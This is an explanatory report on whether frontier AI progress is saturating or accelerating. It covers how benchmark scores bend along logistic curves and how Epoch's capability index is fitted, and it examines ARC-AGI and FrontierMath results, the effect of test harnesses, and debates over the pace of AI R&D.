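# Is frontier AI progress saturating or accelerating? How to tell from benchmarks and model releases

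## What saturation and acceleration mean

Frontier AI progress is the improvement over time of the most capable AI models, chiefly the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers, investors and developers disagree about whether the gains are running out, holding steady or accelerating. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount is about words and graphs, because nobody can measure a model's capability directly and the same results can look like a slowdown or a takeoff depending on how one draws the axis.

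### Models, tests and releases

A frontier model is one of the strongest general-purpose models of its time. The latest in early December 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the industry in the second quarter of that year, put the cost of making a frontier model in the billions of dollars and counted five companies that had been able to spend that much.

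Developers build such a model in stages. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a grader (often a program) scores the attempts, and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to the better ones. A reasoning model has learned, largely through RL, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, dates the first reasoning models to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. As Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out, developers also began to use RL more heavily and to use more computing power on each answer within the same few months, so anyone who compares reasoning models with other models is comparing several changes at once.

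RL also works better in some areas than others. It needs a score, which is easy to produce in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer, but elsewhere is often vague or hard to obtain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A model can therefore improve quickly at proofs and slowly at judgement, and measuring a single rate of progress requires choosing how to average the two.

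A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that manages the model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. A model is released when its developer lets outsiders use it. Release cadence is how often developers release new models, and a lead change happens when another company's model takes the top score.

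Developers also have internal models, which they have trained and may use but have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three at Anthropic, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Public releases therefore lag behind what companies have, and outsiders can rarely tell by how much.

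This report often uses two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models.

The other measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time, and find the task length at which the chance equals the chosen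 probability. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works for two hours. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double.

### Level, rate and change of rate

The level of AI capability is how good the best model is, and the rate of progress is how much that level rises in a year. Acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate. How good the best model is in a given year therefore doesn't show whether progress has sped up or slowed. Similarly, when inflation falls from 8% to 4%, prices are still rising, but more slowly.

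The frontier is the best capability score that any model has reached by a given date. It can never fall, and it stays flat between releases, so short stretches are nearly worthless as evidence of saturation or acceleration. On Epoch AI's table, the frontier was 150 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. GPT-5 Pro raised it to 150.29 two months later, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.06 six weeks after that. Concluding that progress had plateaued in October or surged in November would have meant mistaking noise for a trend, because the 90% interval around GPT-5 Pro's score ran from 148.88 to 152.47, far wider than its 0.29-point gain over GPT-5.

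Saturation has two meanings that are often confused. Benchmark saturation happens when scores on a test approach the maximum, so the test no longer separates strong models. University mathematicians who took a primary-school arithmetic test every year would keep scoring 100%, however much they learned in between. Flat scores near the maximum therefore don't show whether models are still improving. Capability saturation is a lasting fall in the rate at which the frontier improves, measured on tests where scores can still rise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes evaluations as "outpaced by the progress they were built to measure", which is benchmark saturation and, if anything, evidence against capability saturation.

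### Four hypotheses

Most positions on this question fit one of four patterns. The scores below are invented, with one per year on a scale that has no maximum.

| Hypothesis | Score, year 0 to year 4 | Gain in each year |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 100, 110, 116, 119, 120 | 10, 6, 3, 1 |
| Steady rate | 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Level shift | 100, 110, 130, 140, 150 | 10, 20, 10, 10 |
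| Continuing acceleration | 100, 110, 125, 147, 180 | 10, 15, 22, 33 |

A level shift is a one-off jump after which the earlier rate resumes. In year 2, the level-shift series has just doubled its yearly gain and stands at 130, ahead of the accelerating series at 125, so an observer would mistake it for the accelerating one. Only the next year's gains distinguish the two, with the level-shift series gaining 10 and the accelerating series gaining 22.

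That was roughly the situation in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, the model looked like six months of progress in two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd listed possible explanations. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computing power on one training run, which brings future gains forward but cannot be repeated at that pace. Models could also be picking up general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, or AI could be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. An unusually large training run would produce a level shift, while general skills or faster research would produce a continuing acceleration. Todd thought the fluke and the large training run were the most plausible explanations, and said the next one or two large releases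 would be telling.

Some cases fall in between, such as the series 100, 110, 120, 140, 160, with gains of 10, 10, 20 and 20. The rate rose once and stayed at the higher level, so progress accelerated, but the steady-rate hypothesis describes the series perfectly from year 2 onwards. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in real data, where a pair of straight lines, with a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models, did best on three of its four measures. Progress can therefore have accelerated in the past without accelerating now.

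Epoch's exercise is also useful because it turns the hypotheses into curves that can be tested against data. Epoch fitted eight curves to the record up to some date and checked how well each predicted what came afterwards. They ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date and which Epoch labels a "singularity" model. Epoch constrained five of the eight to run straight or bend upwards, so the comparison is a decent test of steady progress against faster progress but a weak test of saturation.

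### Why the answer depends on the scale

Suppose the time horizon of frontier models starts at one hour and doubles every four months. Over the first year it grows to 2, 4 and then 8 hours, so the gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, and after two years it reaches 64 hours. On a graph of hours, this growth looks explosive. The base-2 logarithm of the same horizons, which counts doublings, goes 0, 1, 2, 3 over the first year and forms a straight line.

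The same progress can be slowing on a logarithmic scale and accelerating on a linear one. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months for a year, rising from 1 hour to 8, and then doubles only every eight months, reaching 32 hours sixteen months later. The logarithmic growth rate has halved, but the models gained 24 hours in those sixteen months, compared with 7 in the first twelve.

Progress accelerates on the logarithmic scale only if the doublings come faster over time. If the total number of doublings, counted at equal intervals, goes 0, 1, 3, 7, the time horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 8 and then 128 hours. This is double-exponential growth, a far stronger claim than "exponential progress" in the everyday sense. Epoch AI notes that an exponential curve on a graph of logged time horizons implies this kind of growth.

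Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" need an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. He thinks AI capability has no such scale. A higher benchmark score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it cannot show how much better. Fixing two models' scores at 130 and 150 doesn't solve this. Scales that agree on those two models can still disagree on others, just as two thermometers containing different liquids can agree at 0 and 100 degrees but disagree at 50.

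This objection is correct, but it does not rule out every conclusion about the pace of progress. Write *x* for the score on one scale and *y* = *f*(*x*) for the score on another, where *f* is smooth and always rising. The rates are then linked by *dy/dt* = *f′*(*x*) · *dx/dt*. If progress at the frontier stops, *dx/dt* is zero, so the rate is zero on every scale. If the rate suddenly doubles, *f′*(*x*) is the same just before and just after, so the rate doubles on the other scale too. A gradual change in pace, however, may appear on one scale and not the other, because *f′*(*x*) changes as the score rises and can bend a straight line up or down. Comparisons across a long gap, such as the pace of 2023 with the pace of 2026, have the same problem. Real data also come from a handful of noisy releases, in which a sharp break and a gentle curve can be hard to tell apart.

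From here on, acceleration means a lasting steepening of the trend line for the ECI or for the logarithm of the time horizon, and capability saturation means a lasting flattening. These definitions are practical because both lines have run fairly straight over long stretches, so a departure is easy to see. Nobody has shown that the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large, in any deeper sense, as the step from 150 to 160.

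### Why it matters and who argues what

Todd estimated that if existing trends continued, something like artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most tasks) would probably arrive in three to four years, and that an acceleration could bring it in one to two. A company deciding how much to spend on data centres, or which jobs to hire for, would plan quite differently for these two timelines, and differently again if the frontier levelled off and rivals had to compete on price. A Taipei Times (2024) column described this last scenario, in which AI follows the S-curve of earlier technologies, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then more slowly again.

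The faster AI progresses, the less time there is for safety work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. Precautions that depend on noticing when a model crosses a threshold can come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says AI developers should be required to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

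The case for acceleration relies heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees this as confirming what he already believed. He grants that the public models alone can be read as showing a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

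The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes, wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, at different times, and that both had moved in roughly straight lines before and after. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, expects diminishing returns at every step of AI research to keep the feedback loop weak. His argument is against runaway growth and doesn't imply a plateau.

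Outright claims of a plateau were more prominent in late 2024, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman responded, "There is no wall", according to ABS-CBN's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (2024). Some still make the milder claim that progress will slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's figures for early 2026, accepts that time horizons have grown faster since 2024 but expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable share of compute spending.

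## Why scores on a single benchmark rise fast and then flatten

A benchmark score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so steady progress traces an S-shaped curve on it, slow at the bottom, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. The usual way to describe this curve is the logistic function:

*p* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is a model's predicted score, as a share of the maximum. θ (theta) is the model's ability, on a scale with no maximum, and *b* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals *b* scores 50%. The slope *a* sets how steeply the score rises with ability around that point, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a curve of this shape to the results of many models on many benchmarks to estimate both the models' abilities and the benchmarks'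 difficulties.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 150, and the best model's ability starts at 136 and rises 14 points a year.

| Time | Ability | Score | Gain over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 136 | 6% | |
| 6 months | 143 | 20% | 14 points |
| 12 months | 150 | 50% | 30 points |
| 18 months | 157 | 80% | 30 points |
| 24 months | 164 | 94% | 14 points |
| 30 months | 171 | 98.5% | 4 points |

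Ability rose by exactly 7 points every half-year, but the half-yearly gain in score went from 14 points to 30, fell back to 14 a year later, and then dropped to 4. Someone who saw only the scores might reasonably conclude that progress was accelerating, and later that it had stalled.

Plotting the odds of success on a logarithmic scale removes this bend. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), the number of successes per failure, and they grow by the same factor in every period when ability rises steadily. In the example, they roughly quadruple every half-year, from 0.06 to 0.25, 1, 4 and 16. Steady progress therefore appears as a straight line, and a real acceleration appears as an upward bend.

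The trick works badly for scores near 0% or 100%. Going from 98% to 99%, or from 0.5% to 1%, takes about 3.5 points of ability, which is a quarter of a year's progress in the example. But one ambiguous question or lucky guess can move a score just as far. The problem is worst for new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that few models have done well on the newest tests, so most of the data sit on the flat part of the curve and the estimates of difficulty are probably too high. A score near zero at launch is therefore poor evidence of how far models are from the steep part.

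The slope also affects how fast the score rises. With *a* at 0.4, the same steady progress takes the score from 6% to 94% in one year instead of two. Slopes tend to be steep when the tasks are similar, because a model that can solve one of them can solve most of the others. A benchmark that mixes easy tasks with very hard ones has a gentler slope and stays useful for longer.

### Three tests that filled up

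The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2 kept this format but required more steps of reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goal the player must discover by playing. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI.

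| Benchmark | Launch | Early best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (winner of a 2025 competition) | 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (at launch) | 100% (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% (at launch) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected set) |

The early ARC-AGI-2 figure comes from an open competition, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and doesn't represent the frontier. The winning team used a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny compared with the big developers' models. By mid-2026, the big developers' models scored far higher. *Results*, the scoreboard of the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July, GPT-6 at 95.0% in September and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.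 Over those five months, the share of marks that the best model missed fell by more than half, from 10.8% to 4.2%, even though a gain of less than seven points looks slow.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the benchmark launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored less, on games that people can solve in full. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% around the start of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in early September with the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare companies.

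These scores still do not form a straight line when converted to odds. The odds tripled between the launch and early June, grew more than fivefold by 9 July, fivefold again in the next two weeks, and almost fourfold in the six weeks after that. The logistic curve alone cannot explain this burst in the summer of 2026. The burst may not reflect a jump in general ability, however, because several other things can change the shape of a curve, and most of them affected this test.

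The launch score of about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The later scores come from a comparison by the software company Vellum, based on OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra: 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 87.8% for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 97.6% for Astra. The corrected set has only 43 problems, each worth more than two percentage points, so Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is about four problems. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

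### What else bends a curve

The scoring rule partly explains the pattern on ARC-AGI-3. For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a fairly good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes four times as many moves as the human scores 6% on that level, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that matches the human scores 100%, so the first halving of moves adds 19 points and the second adds 75. Later levels also count for more, and the last of five is worth a third of the game's score. As a result, a model that improves steadily will gain few points at first and many later.

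The slope on this test also seems unusually steep. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people, even in games they could finish. Instead, the results were almost binary. A model that figures out how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. If figuring out unfamiliar games is largely one skill, models that acquire it will go from failing most of the games to passing most of them within a release or two.

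Faulty questions have the opposite effect and can produce a plateau that doesn't reflect the models' abilities. If the answer key marks correct answers as wrong on a tenth of the questions, any perfect model will score 90%. Programming benchmarks usually grade answers with automatic checks, and a check that requires one particular function name will reject working code that uses another.

FrontierMath shows how common such faults can be, even in a test written by experts. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published by Epoch AI in June 2026, was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. Not every error makes a right answer count as wrong. But if all of these had, and Tier 4 had the same share of errors, a perfect model would have scored only 58%, and commentators could have mistaken that ceiling for a limit on AI progress. The correction also means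 that the 5% score at launch and the 97.6% score in September 2026 come from different versions of the test. Even in that worst case, though, 5% on the faulty version corresponds to less than 9% on a sound one, so the correction explains little of the rise.

ARC-AGI-1 may have a small ceiling of this kind. Ten entries on ARC Prize's scoreboard, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, score exactly 98.5%. The hidden set on which ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2024 had 100 tasks, so 98.5% would mean missing one or two. Either a couple of ambiguous tasks or a couple of very hard ones would explain the tie equally well. The test no longer separates these models, although their scores on ARC-AGI-2 still range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

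Scores can also rise because the test questions were in a model's training data. Developers train on enormous amounts of internet text, which can easily include a published benchmark. ARC Prize guards against this by keeping its official test tasks private, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can get around this without a leak. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them, then check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of such puzzles, little in the hidden tasks is new to the model.

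The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, its reasoning referred to the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. That is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to its score. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 games, kept 110 private and deliberately made the private ones different in kind.

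In the formula, training aimed at a test lowers its difficulty *b* for the models that receive it. Scores therefore jump when developers start training for the benchmark, but performance on other kinds of work doesn't improve as much.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize published two sets of ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in a run that cost about $26,000. This harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, in a run that cost about $19,000. This harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can continue from it.

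The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. OpenAI lets users choose how much reasoning Astra does before it acts, from none to full effort. Across these settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had found a similar effect a few weeks earlier. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. They found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score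 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted this as fair because the settings were available to all of OpenAI's customers and had not been developed for his test. He did think comparisons might be unequal if each company's models run with different settings. The Decoder also compares OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones ARC Prize uses for its official scores.

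The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's effect. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol much the same two features in July, and it scored only 38.3% on the easier games, so the harness cannot have produced Astra's 99.9% by itself. The fairest comparison of the two models uses ARC Prize's own harness, with which the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a large gain. Some of that gain may have come before Astra, though. If GPT-5.6 could already play much better than its official score suggested, the curve shows the improvement later than it happened.

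Harnesses also make the most recent scores harder to compare. ARC Prize's scoreboard has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, and its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run. The scores of 97% and above for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and for Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 in November, probably come from similar harnesses. The rise from Opus 5's 30.2% in July to Argon's 97.5% in October therefore probably reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model.

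A harness built for a specific test can raise scores even more. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness from researchers at Duke, but it stayed at 0% on another game. By late July, one entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists self-reported results, had scored 100% on the public games. ARC Prize keeps such systems off its official leaderboard because it says their scores measure the ingenuity of whoever built the harness.

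Spending has a similar effect. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024). A chart that shows only the best score at each date can therefore rise because developers spend more per question.

### Are benchmarks falling faster?

People often argue that AI progress is accelerating because benchmarks now saturate sooner. The ARC series seems to support this. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 was still below 90% five years after launch. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90% within sixteen months, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 within six months, though with the more generous harness.

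However, the time to saturation depends heavily on the best model's score at launch. In the worked example, the score starts at 6% and takes two years to reach 94%. If the same test had launched a year earlier, when the best model would have scored 0.4%, reaching 94% would have taken three years. A test with twice the slope that launched at 6% would have taken one. The pace of progress is the same in all three cases, so anyone who infers acceleration from shrinking lifetimes has to show that the tests were equally far ahead of the models at launch and had similar slopes.

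The ARC tests don't meet this condition. ARC-AGI-1 came out years before the reasoning models that solved it, and Chollet noted that the scores of OpenAI's language models rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to just 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. The successors to ARC-AGI-1 came out when reasoning models already existed. ARC-AGI-2 also reused the format of ARC-AGI-1, so developers' preparation for the first test also helped with the second.

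A list of saturated benchmarks will also show lifetimes shrinking towards the present even if nothing has sped up, because it leaves out the tests that models have not yet saturated. On a list compiled in late 2026, a test from 2020 could have lasted anything up to six years, but a test from early 2026 can appear only if models saturated it within months. The effect is stronger when people compile the list from memory, since a test that was saturated in one summer is easier to remember than one on which scores are rising slowly.

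A better study would choose its benchmarks first and then see what happened to them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) partly does this by examining 60 widely used text benchmarks. It counts a benchmark as saturated when its scores, allowing for uncertainty, no longer reliably separate the best models. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off such as 90%, which models might never reach on a test with faulty questions. But a fair sample would still need an estimate of how hard each benchmark was for the models available at the time, which requires a common scale for models and benchmarks.

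### What a real stall would look like

The curve of scores on a single benchmark can show that models have become better at its tasks, provided the test and the harness stayed the same. It is much weaker evidence about the overall pace of progress, because a new model can improve by very different amounts on different tests. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 55 points with the Standard harness. On a test of routine business workflows, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, measured a rise from 60% to 69%. On the same company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, the two models performed about equally well at Astra's launch, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

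A plateau would be evidence of capability saturation if it came well below the highest achievable score. In the worked example, a model at 94% should gain only 4 points in the next half-year, so a flat result would mean little, but a model at 50% should gain 30, so a flat result would be hard to explain any other way. The questions would also have to be sound, since a bad answer key might be what is capping the scores. Several companies' models would have to stall together, because one company can have a failed training run or hold back its best model. The stall would also have to persist with better harnesses and larger budgets, unlike GPT-5.6's poor showing on ARC-AGI-3 in July. ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 can no longer provide such evidence, since their best scores are all within five points of the maximum.

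Of these histories, the closest to a real stall is that of general-purpose language models on ARC-AGI-1 between 2020 and 2024. OpenAI's models gained only five percentage points from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, even though developers scaled up pretraining enormously. Two people had scored 97% and 98% on the test's private tasks. Systems built for the puzzles did better than the general-purpose models. The winner of a 2020 competition got about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and in the 2024 competition a method that continues to train the model during the test reached 53.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the limit on pretraining was real, and that models that do not reason before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Yet the stall ended within months of the first reasoning models, so it would have been wrong to conclude in mid-2024 that AI progress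 was levelling off, even though pretraining alone was not going to solve these puzzles.

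## Combining many benchmarks into one index

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), however, Epoch AI puts Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, with an uncertainty of about three points either way. The abilities that helped Opus 5 on the puzzle games did little to improve its results on other benchmarks.

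An index like this tracks the overall pace of progress better than any single test. But its scale comes from a statistical fit, and several disagreements about whether progress is accelerating are mainly about how that fit works.

### How the index works

Averaging each model's scores would not work, because the models don't all have scores on the same benchmarks. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once every new model scores near 100%, and the hardest current benchmarks did not exist when GPT-4 came out. A strong model tested only on hard, recent benchmarks would average lower than a weak model tested only on easy, old ones.

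In December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing.

The method works around the gaps by using models that took more than one test. Suppose model A took an old reading test and a mathematics test, and model B took the same mathematics test and a new programming test. A's results show how much harder the mathematics test is than the reading test, and B's results show how much harder the programming test is than the mathematics test. All three tests and both models can then go on one scale, even though neither model took all three tests.

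In practice, a computer works out every position at once. The predicted scores follow the logistic curve from the previous section, so each model has one unknown, its capability, and each benchmark has two, its difficulty and its slope. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, there are 255 unknowns. In the original version, the computer started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

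The resulting capabilities rise in a fairly straight line over time. The method doesn't assume this trend, because the calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power.

The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between them matters. So does doubling all the differences and halving all the slopes. The paper fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one of the paper's units is about 24 points on the public index.

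Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

If a model scored 59% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI, the first result would suggest an ECI of 150 and the second an ECI of 145. If the two tests are equally noisy, the combined estimate will be close to 145, because a five-point difference in ECI changes the ARC-AGI score by about 24 percentage points and the WeirdML score by only 10.

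### What the Bayesian version changed

By late 2026, Epoch had replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. The least-squares fit finds a single best value for each unknown, and resampling the benchmark results shows how much that value could vary. The Bayesian fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a range of plausible values for each. Epoch reports the mean of a model's range as its ECI and the span from the 5th to the 95th percentile as its 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval is relative to them.

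The new version also handles noise differently. Least squares treats a miss of two percentage points as equally serious whether the expected score is 50% or 98%. In the Bayesian version, the expected noise shrinks towards both ends of the scale:

standard deviation = 2*s*√(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and *s*, which the fit estimates separately for each benchmark, is the noise at an expected score of 50%. At 98%, the noise is 28% of what it is at 50%, so a small difference between the actual and expected scores counts for more near the top. By a rough calculation, a score near 98% used to carry about 0.6% as much information about a model's capability as a score near 50%, and now carries about 8% as much. This helps when the best models are close to the maximum on many tests, but it also gives faulty answer keys more influence.

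The entry requirement has also become stricter. The original paper kept any model with results on at least four benchmarks. Now at least four of a model's scores must lie between 10% and 90%, which is harder to meet as models improve.

### Two descriptions of the same speed-up

Epoch has published two accounts of the trend. In one, Epoch AI has the frontier rising by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In the other, Epoch AI draws separate lines for two kinds of model, and finds 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. These are some of the models that set records in their series:

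| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Anchor |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Anchor |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

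The two accounts give nearly the same recent rate but different earlier rates, partly because their data start at different dates. The 8-point figure uses data back to December 2021, while the non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, just before a very slow year.

This slow year stands out against the older scores. In the edition behind the 8-point figure, Epoch AI scored Google's GLaM at 109.0 in December 2021 and GPT-4 at 125.8 fifteen months later, a rise of about 13 points a year. GPT-4 Turbo then added only 1.5 points by April 2024. The average of 8 points a year therefore combines a period of fast growth with one of almost none, and if the early scores are right, 2024 may have been a recovery from a lull. But the early scores are unreliable. GLaM's interval is 27 points wide, and Epoch AI urges caution about anything before 2023. The claim that progress nearly doubled therefore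 depends on an earlier rate that is much less certain than the later one.

The accounts also differ in how they represent the arrival of reasoning models. At release, o1-mini scored 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about a year of progress at the rate of non-reasoning models. Two separate lines can show that jump as a step, but a single line with a bend is continuous, so it can only fit the jump by turning upwards earlier or more steeply. This is probably why the bend falls in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

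The non-reasoning line also includes models that were behind the frontier. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, after o1 had scored 142.7. The line roughly indicates how the frontier would have moved without reasoning models, though by then developers were putting much of their effort elsewhere. The 8-to-15 account describes only the actual record.

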